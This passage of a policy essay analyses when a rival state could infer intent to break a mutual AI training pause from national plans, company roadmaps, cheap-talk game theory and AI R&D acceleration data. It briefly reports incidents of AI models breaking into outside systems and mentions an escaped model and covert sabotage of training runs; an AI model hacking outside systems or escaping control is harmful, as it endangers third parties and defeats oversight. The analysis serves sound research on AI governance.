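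A pause that began in 2027 would start with both national plans in force, since the 15th Five-Year Plan runs until 2030 and the Action Plan has no end date. If publishing such a plan freed the other side to restart, both sides could restart on the first day. To prevent this, the parties would have to exempt existing plans or withdraw the relevant passages. They would then have to agree on what counts as a new plan, including whether an annual update or a speech about the old plan would qualify.

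### Made in China 2025

The best older test is Made in China 2025, the industrial plan China's State Council issued in 2015. It set a target for the country to supply 40% of its own core components and key materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025. Analysts have usually applied those figures to chips, where China depended most on foreign suppliers.

China missed the chip target by a wide margin. IC Insights, a market research firm, estimated that factories in China, including foreign-owned ones, made 15.9% by value of the chips the country used in 2020, up from 10.2% in 2010. Companies with headquarters in China supplied only 5.9%. China therefore reached about 40% of its target counting foreign-owned factories, and about 15% counting only companies with headquarters in China. In 2022 the firm expected factories in China to supply about 21% in 2026, far below 70%.

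China still depended heavily on foreign chips at the end of the plan's ten years, at least for the chips that matter most in AI. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that the best American-designed AI chips were around four times as capable as the best Chinese-made ones. He also said that China had imported more than $400 billion of semiconductors in 2024 (Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*). The import figure overstates China's own needs, because many of those chips are re-exported inside phones and computers, and Chhabra was arguing for tighter export controls. But the conclusion that China remained far from self-sufficient in advanced chips does not depend on either figure alone.

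The failure came from a lack of equipment rather than money. In 2014 China had set up a national chip fund that raised about 139 billion yuan in its first phase, which made chips one of the better-funded parts of the programme. But only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and China cannot legally buy them. Chhabra described China as struggling to make advanced chips at scale without these machines.

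Electric car sales, by contrast, far exceeded their target under the same plan. A 2015 technical roadmap set a target for Chinese brands to sell 3 million electric and plug-in cars a year by 2025. In 2024, car makers in China sold almost 13 million, most of them from Chinese brands. A rival would have badly underestimated car sales if it had discounted the whole plan because of the chip figures, but it would also have been wrong to believe the whole plan, because the self-sufficient chip industry still does not exist.

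In 2018, before either result was known, the Trump administration repeatedly cited Made in China 2025 to justify tariffs on Chinese goods. Chinese leaders then largely stopped mentioning the plan in public, but the government kept funding the industry and raised a second, larger phase of the chip fund in 2019. The target had been a poor forecast, and the leaders' later silence was no better a guide to what China was doing.

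Kreab's *Weekly China Insight* (2026), published by a consultancy, describes the 15th Five-Year Plan as moving away from chip self-sufficiency as the main measure of success and towards the use of AI throughout the economy. China's priorities may have changed, but a government that has missed a target also has a reason to prefer a different one. According to the new plan, China "accomplished with success" the main objectives of the previous plan. It did meet at least one target, as core digital industries passed 10.5% of the economy against a goal of 10%. But an outsider who relied only on such official assessments would rarely find a failure.

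### How each side has read the other

Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, overstated parts of China's new AI plan when he summarised it for a Washington audience in November 2017. He said China would catch up by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030. The 2020 claim is fair, but for 2025 the State Council had hoped only that *some* technologies would lead the world. "Dominate" was Schmidt's word, and the closest phrase in the plan, "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology", is ambitious but comes from a passage about research influence.

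China's 2030 goal is less definite in Chinese than it can sound in English. The adjective *zhuyao* can mean "main" or "major", and Chinese has no articles, so "the world's primary AI innovation center" and "a major AI innovation centre of the world" are both reasonable translations. If Arden had made a declared aim of supremacy its trigger, whether this goal met it would depend on the translation.

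Some observers still read Chinese policy as a bid for dominance. Chhabra told the senators that the Chinese Communist Party wants "run-the-table dominance" of the most critical technologies rather than coexistence. His claim covered the Party's whole technology strategy, and the evidence for it included industrial policy and control of minerals as well as AI. *Intelligent everything*, from the Australian research centre USSC, treats AI Plus as a continuation of the 2017 ambition to lead. The defence publisher Janes highlights the armed forces' move towards "intelligentised" warfare in the 15th Five-Year Plan.

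Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, gave an early assessment of China's national AI plan in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018). Ding scored each country's AI potential on hardware, data, research and companies, and gave China 17 points out of 100 and the United States 33. China led only in access to data. Ding also argued that ministries, local governments, companies and laboratories were pursuing their own interests under the plan's name, so a central government document poorly described what China as a whole would do. Ding's later work focuses on how well countries spread technologies through their economies. Ding argues that people who judge China by its inventions overrate its power, because it has been weaker at spreading technology.

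In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that American claims that China is racing for decisive supremacy in AI go well beyond the evidence. He also argues that these claims risk creating the race they describe by giving both sides a reason to hurry.

Ding and Ó hÉigeartaigh seem to be right that the plan is weak evidence of intent, because its dozens of aims, from elderly care to defence, can support almost any theory of what Beijing wants. Their argument is less useful for judging how capable China is. Ding's index is eight years old, and even Chhabra, who stressed China's shortage of chips, described Chinese laboratories as close behind American ones. Specialists still disagree about the newest plan. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that many researchers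 noticed a confident tone in it, while Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, sees much hype and no guarantee of success.

Chinese officials have read foreign plans in much the same way. In the 2017 plan, the State Council justified its own effort partly by saying that major developed countries were "intensifying the introduction of plans and strategies" for AI. The Obama administration had published such a strategy nine months earlier. American plans have since become blunter. The introduction to the Action Plan, in the copy that Chiang reproduces, calls "unquestioned and unchallenged" global dominance a national security imperative. Three days after the plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang warned a conference in Shanghai that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation.

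Each government has therefore responded to the other's plans by writing more ambitious ones. If Brevia's new plan is partly a reply to Arden's last one, Arden will learn less from it about what Brevia would have done unprovoked.

### Two company roadmaps

Company roadmaps are usually shorter than national plans and have nearer dates. In October 2025 Sam Altman made public OpenAI's internal goals of having an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of chips, and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that OpenAI might fail completely. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal on schedule and was still aiming for March 2028.

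A rival that took OpenAI's first goal seriously would have had eleven months' notice of an important step, which is much more useful than anything in the national plans. But "intern" has no agreed definition, and OpenAI chose the word, the date and the test. A rival could therefore have known that something was coming without knowing how much it would speed up research. The 2028 goal also lacks an agreed definition, is harder to reach, and would very probably require training that a pause forbids.

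Elon Musk's schedule for Grok 5, the next major model from his company xAI, was less reliable. In August 2025 Musk said the model would be out before the end of the year. By November the date had slipped to the first quarter of 2026. A year later the model had still not been released, and Musk was predicting, according to International Business Times UK, that within two or three months it would overtake Claude Opus 5.5, a model Anthropic had already released.

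xAI kept releasing improved models under Grok 4 numbers while the date for Grok 5 slipped. A rival that had made the release of "Grok 5" its trigger for restarting would have waited more than a year while xAI's systems improved. A rival that instead restarted in August 2025, because a much stronger model was due by December, would have acted on a date that xAI missed.

### Which plans came true

| Statement | Named budget | Responsible body | Time allowed | Result |
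|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made in China 2025: 40% of chips by 2020 | Yes, a national chip fund | Yes | 5 years | About 16%, or 6% from Chinese companies |
| Made in China 2025: 3 million electric cars a year by 2025 | Subsidies, no single fund | Yes | 10 years | Far exceeded |
| 2017 AI plan: core industry above 400 billion yuan by 2025 | No | Yes | 8 years | Exceeded, on official figures |
| Genesis Mission: first working platform | No, depended on Congress | Yes | 270 days | First demonstration on day 212 |
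| OpenAI: research intern by September 2026 | No | The company | 11 months | Met |
| xAI: Grok 5 by the end of 2025 | No | The company | About 4 months | More than 10 months late |

Named budgets did not correlate with success among the six statements. The chip target had the clearest funding and missed by the most. Every statement had somebody responsible for it, so that feature does not distinguish the goals that were met from those that were missed. It might if the table included the vaguer hopes in the same documents, such as exploring general AI. Goals with near dates did no better than those with distant ones. Two of the three goals due within a year were met, as were two of the three with five years or more, and xAI missed the nearest date.

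A past record probably helps most when it concerns the same goal. Anyone who saw the chip figures for 2020 could have predicted the failure in 2025. OpenAI's success in September should make a rival somewhat more confident that OpenAI will meet its March 2028 goal, but no more confident about its building plans, which, like Stargate, depend on lenders and power companies as well as on research.

Whether the planner controls what a goal requires seems to matter more than any of these features. The Energy Department already had supercomputers and laboratories, and China could make its own batteries and cars. But to make advanced chips, China needed machines that other governments could withhold.

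Six cases are far too few to establish a rule, and they are not a random sample, since people remember famous successes and failures. For three of the four goals that were met, the announcer defined the goal or measured the result. Of the three goals that outsiders could easily check, only the one for electric cars was met. A table of announcements also leaves out advances that nobody announced. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American investors with a strong reasoning model that no national plan had predicted.

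All six statements also date from a time when those who made them were free to go ahead. Under a pause, both countries would already have chips, data centres and researchers, so whether a plan for a more capable model was carried out would depend mostly on whether the government allowed the training.

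## When does a statement of intent tell a rival anything?

Under a pause, a government's most important decision is whether to allow training, and its rival cannot observe that decision. Arden can only watch what Brevia does and listen to what it says. A statement helps Arden only if Brevia would be much more or much less likely to make it when planning to break the pause than when planning to keep it. If Brevia would be about as likely to make it either way, Arden learns almost nothing, however alarming the statement sounds.

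### Two announcements with assumed numbers

Suppose Arden's analysts put the chance that Brevia means to break the pause at 10%, and Brevia then announces a big computing plan. The analysts think that a Brevia preparing to break out would announce such a plan with probability 0.6, since it would want the capacity. A Brevia with no such intention would do so with probability 0.5, because governments also announce these projects to please voters, investors and suppliers. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives

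(0.10 × 0.6) ÷ (0.10 × 0.6 + 0.90 × 0.5) = 0.06 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 12%.

In 1,000 such cases, 100 rivals would intend to break the pause, and 60 of them would announce a plan. But 450 of the 900 rivals that intended to keep the pause would also announce one.

Now suppose Brevia repudiates its pledge by officially declaring that it is no longer bound. The analysts think Brevia would do this with probability 0.3 if it meant to break out and 0.01 if it meant to stay. The same formula gives a probability of 0.03 ÷ 0.039, or about 77%, that Brevia means to break out.

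| What Arden observes | Probability if Brevia means to break the pause | Probability if it does not | New chance, starting from 10% | New chance, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A big computing plan | 0.6 | 0.5 | 12% | 34% |
| An official statement that the pledge no longer binds | 0.3 | 0.01 | 77% | 93% |
| The same statement, if bluffing is more common | 0.3 | 0.05 | 40% | 72% |
| No such statement | 0.7 | 0.99 | 7% | 23% |

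The 77% figure depends heavily on how often a government that intends to stay would threaten to leave, perhaps to win a concession. If that probability is 0.05 rather than 0.01, the figure falls to 40%. Seven in ten violators never make the official statement, so its absence (last row) should reassure Arden only slightly.

Several weak announcements could in principle add up to strong evidence. Five computing plans, each as informative as the one above, would raise the chance from 10% to about 22% if they were independent. Such plans are rarely independent, because a minister's speech, an energy plan and a company's press release often describe the same buildings.

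How sure Arden should be before it restarts is a separate question, which depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. The inputs are hard to choose because nobody has data on how rivals talk during an AI pause, but economists and political scientists have worked out when the two probabilities should be close together and when they should be far apart.

### When talk is credible

In *Cheap Talk*, the economists Farrell and Rabin (1996) use the term for messages that require no sacrifice to send, bind nobody and can't be verified. They point out that such messages can still be informative, though some economists had dismissed them as worthless, because a listener who believes something false will often act in a way that also hurts the speaker. A speaker who expects this has a reason to tell the truth.

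Their simplest example is a job applicant who knows how able she is, while the employer doesn't. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she tells the truth and the employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays more and nobody can easily monitor her work, she claims to be very able whether or not she is, and the employer learns nothing. Brevia's promise to keep the pause is much like the claim of an applicant who wants the better-paid job, because Brevia would like Arden to stay paused whatever Brevia itself intends to do.

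Between these extremes, talk can be informative but vague. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a well-informed sender whose preferences differ somewhat from the receiver's. They proved that in equilibrium the sender in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies. In the most informative equilibrium, the receiver does better when the two sides' preferences are more similar.

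In an example with assumed numbers, Brevia knows what share of its announced data halls it will finish, while Arden considers every share from 0 to 100% equally likely. Arden wants an accurate estimate so that it can plan its own building. Brevia wants Arden's estimate to be five percentage points too high, which would bring prestige without provoking a building race. Arden can't trust exact claims, because if Arden believed them, Brevia would add five points, and if Arden subtracted five, Brevia would add ten. But Brevia can credibly make three rough claims: "small" (up to 13%), "medium" (13–47%) and "large" (above 47%). If the true share is just over 13%, Brevia would like Arden to believe about 18%. "Small" would lead Arden to guess 7% and "medium" 30%, which are equally far from 18%. If the true share is any lower, Brevia prefers the honest claim, "small", because "medium" would exaggerate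 too much.

If Brevia wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, none of its claims would be informative. Even if it wanted to exaggerate by only five points, "large" would cover more than half of the possible project sizes, so the most impressive claim would also be the vaguest. This vagueness fits the mixed record of the large pledges of 2025. Arden can therefore learn something about the size of Brevia's project from what Brevia says, but nothing about whether Brevia will keep the pause.

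### Promises to cooperate

Statements about one's own plans raise an extra problem because the speaker can still change those plans. Farrell and Rabin propose two tests. A message is *self-signaling* if only a speaker who means it would want it believed. It is *self-committing* if being believed gives the speaker a reason to follow through. "I'm going to the Italian restaurant", said to a friend the speaker wants to eat with, passes both tests. "I will cooperate", said in a prisoner's dilemma, fails both, because the speaker benefits from the other player's cooperation whether or not the statement is true, and does better by not cooperating even if believed.

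In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*, the game theorist Robert Aumann (1990) described a promise that is self-committing but not self-signaling. Two hunters each choose between stag and rabbits. If both hunt stag, each gets 9. If both hunt rabbits, each gets 7. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other, with all the rabbits, gets 8. Hunting stag together is best for both, but a hunter needs to be at least 87.5% sure of the other before risking it. A promise to hunt stag is self-committing because a hunter who expects the other to believe it does best by keeping it. It is not self-signaling because a hunter who secretly plans to catch rabbits also gains from being believed, getting 8 instead of 7. Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt stag gives neither hunter any information about what the other will do.

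A reciprocal pause closely resembles a case Farrell and Rabin discuss, in which two firms each restrict output for as long as the other does. Each firm does best to keep the deal if the other will, but a firm that plans to cheat would also propose it, because it profits while its rival holds back. But they note that only a sincere firm would want to propose the deal if its collapse would leave the cheat much worse off than if there had never been one. Two states that both feared a hurried and uncontrolled AI race after a collapse might be in that position, and their promises would then be more credible.

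People also believe each other more than Aumann's argument suggests they should. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000) reports stag hunts with students in Barcelona, in which one player in each pair could first send a written message saying what they intended to do. With messages, 86% of pairs reached the best outcome, compared with 13% to 21% of pairs without them, depending on the payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma, 79% of senders promised to cooperate, but only about a tenth of those who promised did so.

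Clark and colleagues, in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, got weaker results from a stag hunt in which both players sent messages. According to Charness, their subjects announced the cooperative choice 81% of the time but made it 42% of the time, compared with 19% when there were no messages. Talk helped there too, but most pairs still failed to reach the best outcome.

Charness also ran a version in which senders chose their action *before* writing the message, and behaviour came much closer to Aumann's prediction. A public promise to stay in the pause may influence what Brevia's cabinet does if it is still undecided. If the cabinet has already approved a secret training run, the promise is only an attempt to keep Arden paused, and Arden usually can't tell which is the case. The students were also playing for about $10 each, and a government with far more at stake would probably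 be less trusting.

### Can talk prevent an arms race?

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) gives the most optimistic result for rivals. In its model, two states each decide whether to build a new weapon. Nearly all states would prefer that neither built it, but every state would rather build than be the only one without it. Building costs some states more than others, and neither state knows the other's cost. A few have costs so low that they would build whatever the other did.

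Fear of those few states can spread. Suppose a state loses 10 if it alone lacks the weapon and gains 0.1 if it alone has it, and the cost of building is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. Only about 1% of states would build whatever their rivals did. But some others with low costs will build to protect themselves against that 1%, which raises the share to almost 3%. More states then build to protect themselves against those, and the share rises to 5%, 7%, 10% and eventually 100%, although almost no state wanted an arms race.

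Baliga and Sjöström then let each state call itself a "dove" or a "hawk" before it decides. They find an equilibrium that works as follows:

- Normal states say "dove", and do not build if the other side also says "dove".
- Very tough states, including all those that would build regardless, also say "dove" and then build.
- Fairly tough states, which mostly want to match whatever the other side does, say "hawk".
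- Two hawks both refrain from building, since each has shown that it is not one of the toughest. A hawk and a dove both build.

If few enough states would always build, most encounters are between two normal states, and the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to nearly zero.

So in this equilibrium a threatening announcement never comes from the most dangerous kind of rival, which poses as peaceful. But Arden couldn't ignore such an announcement. When only one side talks tough, both build, and the prospect of this helps stop normal states from talking tough. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) also concludes that statements adversaries can make without sacrificing anything can change what states believe about each other's intentions. In Trager's model, a threatened state can do more than back down or stand firm, and in practice such states often find new allies, build arms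 or strike first. A hostile statement can therefore harm the state that makes it, even if making it required no sacrifice.

It's unclear how far the Baliga and Sjöström result carries over to AI. The result holds only if a side gains little from being the only one with the new weapon. If that gain is large, the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma and talk no longer helps. This is more likely if a lead in AI helps to produce a bigger lead, though a serious fear of losing control would make it less likely. Even when the gain is small, there is always another equilibrium in which both sides ignore whatever is said.

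### Speeches, budgets, contracts and deposits

Brevia could make its intentions more believable by giving something up or risking a penalty. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways for leaders to do this. They can sink costs, by spending money at the outset that they won't get back, or tie their hands, by arranging to suffer later if they don't follow through. The penalty may be anger among their own citizens. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged that real leaders sometimes bluff.

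*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more kinds of cost. A government pays *installment costs* in the future whether or not it carries out its threat or promise, as with the upkeep of a foreign base. It pays *reducible costs* at the start but can recover or offset them if it follows through. These categories help classify the steps from a plan to a building.

| Step | Main cost to Brevia | How Brevia could still back out |
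|---|---|---|
| Speech | Some embarrassment later, a weak way of tying hands | Stop mentioning the project |
| Budget law | Political effort now, and installment costs if the spending is mandatory | Amend the law or leave the money unspent |
| Signed contract | A penalty for cancelling, which ties hands | Pay the penalty or pass the contract to another buyer |
| Deposit | A sunk cost if Brevia loses it either way, a reducible cost if it counts towards the price | Forfeit the deposit |

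The order is approximate. A contract with a heavy cancellation penalty commits Brevia more firmly than a small deposit does, and a budget law may be almost irreversible in one country but routine to amend in another.

Quek tested the four kinds of cost in survey experiments with 1,707 American adults, who judged whether a fictional country would carry out a threat of war. Most kinds made the threat more believable only when the cost was high, but reducible costs did so even when it was low. If governments react similarly, even a modest deposit that counts towards the price might make Brevia's building plan more convincing, though findings about a territorial threat may not apply to a data centre.

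But Arden could be convinced that Brevia will build and still doubt that it will break the pause. A costly signal distinguishes two kinds of government only if one of them would be unwilling to pay for it. Suppose the finished halls would be worth $450 billion to Brevia if it only wanted to run existing models, and $600 billion if it also meant to train new ones. In either case it would pay $400 billion for them, and it would put down a $20 billion deposit. The deposit therefore rules out mere boasting, but it hardly changes the odds that Brevia means to train new models rather than only run existing ones.

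Arden should therefore look for spending that makes sense mainly for training. For example, Brevia might pay a lot extra to link all its chips closely enough for one enormous run. It would have less need for those links if it were serving hospitals. Brevia can offer reassurance in the same way, by letting inspectors into the halls. An honest Brevia would lose some secrecy and convenience, but a cheating Brevia could have to give up its whole plan.

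A large building project is also a reason to react because of the capability it adds, whatever it reveals about intentions. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, observed that mobilising troops both costs money and raises the chance of winning a war, and showed that bluffing then becomes possible. Data halls are similar, since they would leave Brevia better placed to break the pause even if it had built them for something else.

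*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It describes two difficulties that would also affect promises to keep a pause. First, the gains from a decisive lead could be so large that a penalty that looks severe today would look trivial later. Second, a government's intentions can change, because new people take office or the same people see a new opportunity. An honest promise a government makes in month one of the pause is thus weaker evidence of its intentions by month ten. Patell and Guest still think reassurance could help, because a rival that is unsure whether a decisive lead is even possible may need only a little of it.

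### Would a violator announce anything?

A government that meant to train in secret would have good reason to keep quiet. Announcing a $400 billion project invites journalists, satellite analysts and foreign intelligence services to study its data centres, and the government could start training on chips it already owns. It might also talk peacefully to keep its rival from reacting, as the very tough states do in Baliga and Sjöström's model when they call themselves doves. The two economists cite Hitler as a real example. In 1935 Germany signed a naval accord that limited its fleet to 35% of the British one. Goebbels later boasted that Germany had hidden its real goals from its enemies until it was well armed.

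If most violators want secrecy, public plans come disproportionately from governments with other motives, such as winning an election or attracting investment. Suppose a violator would announce a big computing plan with probability only 0.3, and other governments still with probability 0.5. Brevia's announcement should then make Arden *less* suspicious, lowering its estimate of the chance that Brevia means to break the pause from 10% to about 6%.

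Some governments, however, would prefer to leave the pause openly. They might want to avoid the disgrace of being caught, or need public money and new power stations that they can't get quietly. For them, a big computing plan could be preparation for a formal exit, letting them start large-scale training the day after they withdraw.

Suppose the 10% chance that Brevia means to break the pause is made up of a 6% chance of a secret violation and a 4% chance of an open exit. Secret violators announce with probability 0.4 and open leavers with probability 0.9, so the weighted average is the original figure of 0.6. After an announcement, the chance of a secret violation falls from 6% to about 5%, while the chance of an open exit rises from 4% to about 7%. The total rises only from 10% to about 12%, but Arden now has more reason to watch for a formal withdrawal and slightly less to search for hidden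 training.

The wording of an announcement can shift these numbers more than the size of the project does. A minister who calls the pause a mistake, or promises models better than any built before it, is probably preparing the public for an exit. Promising shorter hospital queues may serve the same purpose, but a government that meant to stay in the pause would promise that too.

### Washington on 29 September 2026

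No pause was in force on 29 September 2026, but the White House sent two messages that day which a rival could easily have misread. President Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to four layers of oversight:

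1. internal controls on what their models can do and how they behave, during training and in use;
2. an internal team that checks those controls;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives the others' reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The signatories accepted that laws might eventually follow but took on no new legal duties. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of penalties and said companies could apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Trump also backed more data centres that day, telling reporters that communities should oppose them only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor". Basu (2026), in *Trump's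 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the companies' terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves.

Officials in Beijing do not appear to have responded publicly, so one can only reason about what they could have inferred from the accord. It was very little evidence of whether Washington would slow down. The American government could have signed it as a first step towards slowing down, but a government determined to race would also gladly have signed, since the accord required almost nothing of it and might calm a public worried by several incidents in which AI models had broken into outside systems. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the purpose was to assure Americans that the technology was trustworthy. Nothing in the accord's four layers limits how capable a model may be, so the companies could fully comply and still train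 as fast as they liked.

Trump's support for data centres was no more informative, because it was not new. His administration had been promoting AI construction for more than a year, and in February the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) had announced the administration's rejection of global AI governance. Chinese analysts had presumably already taken this into account. Trump was also answering Americans who didn't want a data centre nearby, and a president who intended to keep a pause might have said the same.

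Beijing could have learned more from the White House's decision not to impose binding rules. A pause between states would require the American government to stop private companies from training, but after a run of serious incidents it settled for a voluntary accord. That is some evidence that Washington was then unwilling to restrain its companies by law, though it is not conclusive, because the accord left an opening for later legislation. The participants disagreed about whether more was needed. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the job as done.

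The companies' promise to stop their models from hacking outside systems was probably the most believable part. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all had to disclose such incidents and had their own reasons to prevent more. China also has an interest in preventing them, since an escaped model could break into Chinese systems.

Beijing could also have gone wrong by taking the words too literally. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they had written "artificial intelligence". If a pause had allowed one side to withdraw when the other declared that it was pursuing superintelligence, a change of vocabulary could have been enough to end it. Company announcements create a similar risk. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program had mastered the board game Go,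 as an extension of American state power. An analyst in Beijing who thought this way might have counted OpenAI's launch of a new personal assistant on 29 September as a third message from Washington.

The same words would have been stronger evidence of an intent to leave if they had been said during a pause. Trump vowed that day not to "stifle" the technology, which was ordinary language in a race. A president who meant to keep a pause would have had good reason to avoid it, because it would alarm the other side. If one in five presidents who meant to keep the pause would talk that way, compared with three in five who meant to leave, Beijing's estimate of the chance that the president meant to leave would rise from 10% to 25%.

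## How much time is lost by waiting for training or finished capabilities?

Weak evidence can justify a quick response if a slow one would achieve nothing. Brevia's computing plan may raise the chance of a breach only from 10% to 12%, but Arden's ministers could argue that waiting for better evidence would leave Arden too far behind to recover. Whether they are right depends mainly on how fast a rival that broke the pause could catch up, and whether it would have to build anything first.

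### Why a late response may be worthless

A late response is most likely to be worthless if, as Amodei argues, AI increasingly builds its own successors. The most direct evidence that this is happening is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had unusually deep access to Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. It also reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

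Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Suppose Brevia trains for six months before Arden responds. At twice the old rate of progress, Brevia gains what used to take a year, and at ten times the old rate, what used to take five. If that lead keeps growing after Arden restarts, Arden will have brought back the dangers of a race without recovering its position.

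The evidence for such rapid compounding is weak. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic ranges from about 1.3 to 3 times, and at the lower end six months would be worth only about eight months without the speed-up. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, a government can't assume that the speed-up will stay at two times.

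### What six months of progress might mean

METR also tracks AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can do. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time (METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the horizon on largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours.

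If Brevia kept up that pace for six months while Arden stood still, its time horizon would grow by a factor of

2^(6 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 3.2.

It would rise from 27 hours, about three and a half working days, to roughly 86 hours, or almost eleven working days. That is a large advantage, but rivals have tolerated gaps of this kind. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models around seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

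The doubling time is probably the most reliable part of this calculation. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons are much less certain. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so if the measured horizon is 27 hours, the true one could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. In January METR (2026) had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

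The pace has also changed over time. METR's original data showed the time horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and at that pace it would grow by a factor of only 1.8 in six months. The same factor also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

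Completing long software tasks is also only part of what Brevia would need to use its lead. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the results useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than projected. Some gap is expected because real work is messier than test tasks, but one this large is a good reason not to treat a factor of 3.2 on METR's scale as a factor of 3.2 in power.

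Finally, the trend comes from an open race in which companies learn from each other's products and papers. A country training alone and in secret would have less to learn from and probably progress more slowly.

### Stopping a project before it is complete

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, favour acting before a rival's project is complete. (Schmidt is the former Google chairman who overstated China's AI plan in 2017.) They argue that a state with a vastly more powerful AI would threaten its rivals' survival whether it kept control of the AI or lost it. They therefore expect rivals to disable such a project before it nears completion, and think this prospect can deter states from starting one. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

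In Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, a state responds with sabotage rather than a restart. It begins with espionage and moves on to covert interference, such as hacking a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that fails, the state might openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply or, in the extreme case, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues have little faith in a pause because, they argue, armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, and without verification each side would carry on for fear of the other's secret work. They also expect states to break any treaty that isn't backed by a threat of force.

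Their argument is a good reason not to wait for a finished model, but a weaker reason to act on an announcement. They want to stop an actual bid for dominance, and they recommend inspections so that rivals don't attack data centres that merely run services for consumers. Under their approach, Arden could use Brevia's $400 billion plan to decide where to send its spies and inspectors, but the plan would not show that the halls were a legitimate target.

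Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), cited in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), argue that technological advances can make deterrence temporary. A state might learn to protect its training runs from sabotage, or to finish them before anyone noticed. A pause that depends on the threat of a restart has the same problem, and Gan uses a model to estimate how quickly that threat would weaken.

### How long a rival needs to catch up

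Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers a leader and a follower that agree to pause when the follower is six months behind. The leader's AI has just become able to automate machine-learning engineering. At full speed, the leader would need another 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

If the follower secretly resumes work, it advances partly through its own research and partly through knowledge that reaches it from the leader (diffusion). In Gan's calibration, diffusion closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and at first accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. As the gap shrinks, the follower has less to learn from the leader, so it slows down and relies more on its own research. It therefore needs 12 months to close a six-month gap.

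A simplified version, in which the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, makes the reasoning easier to see. If *G* is the gap, *a* the speed of the follower's own research and *δ* the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, then

catch-up time = (1 ÷ *δ*) × ln(1 + *δG* ÷ *a*).

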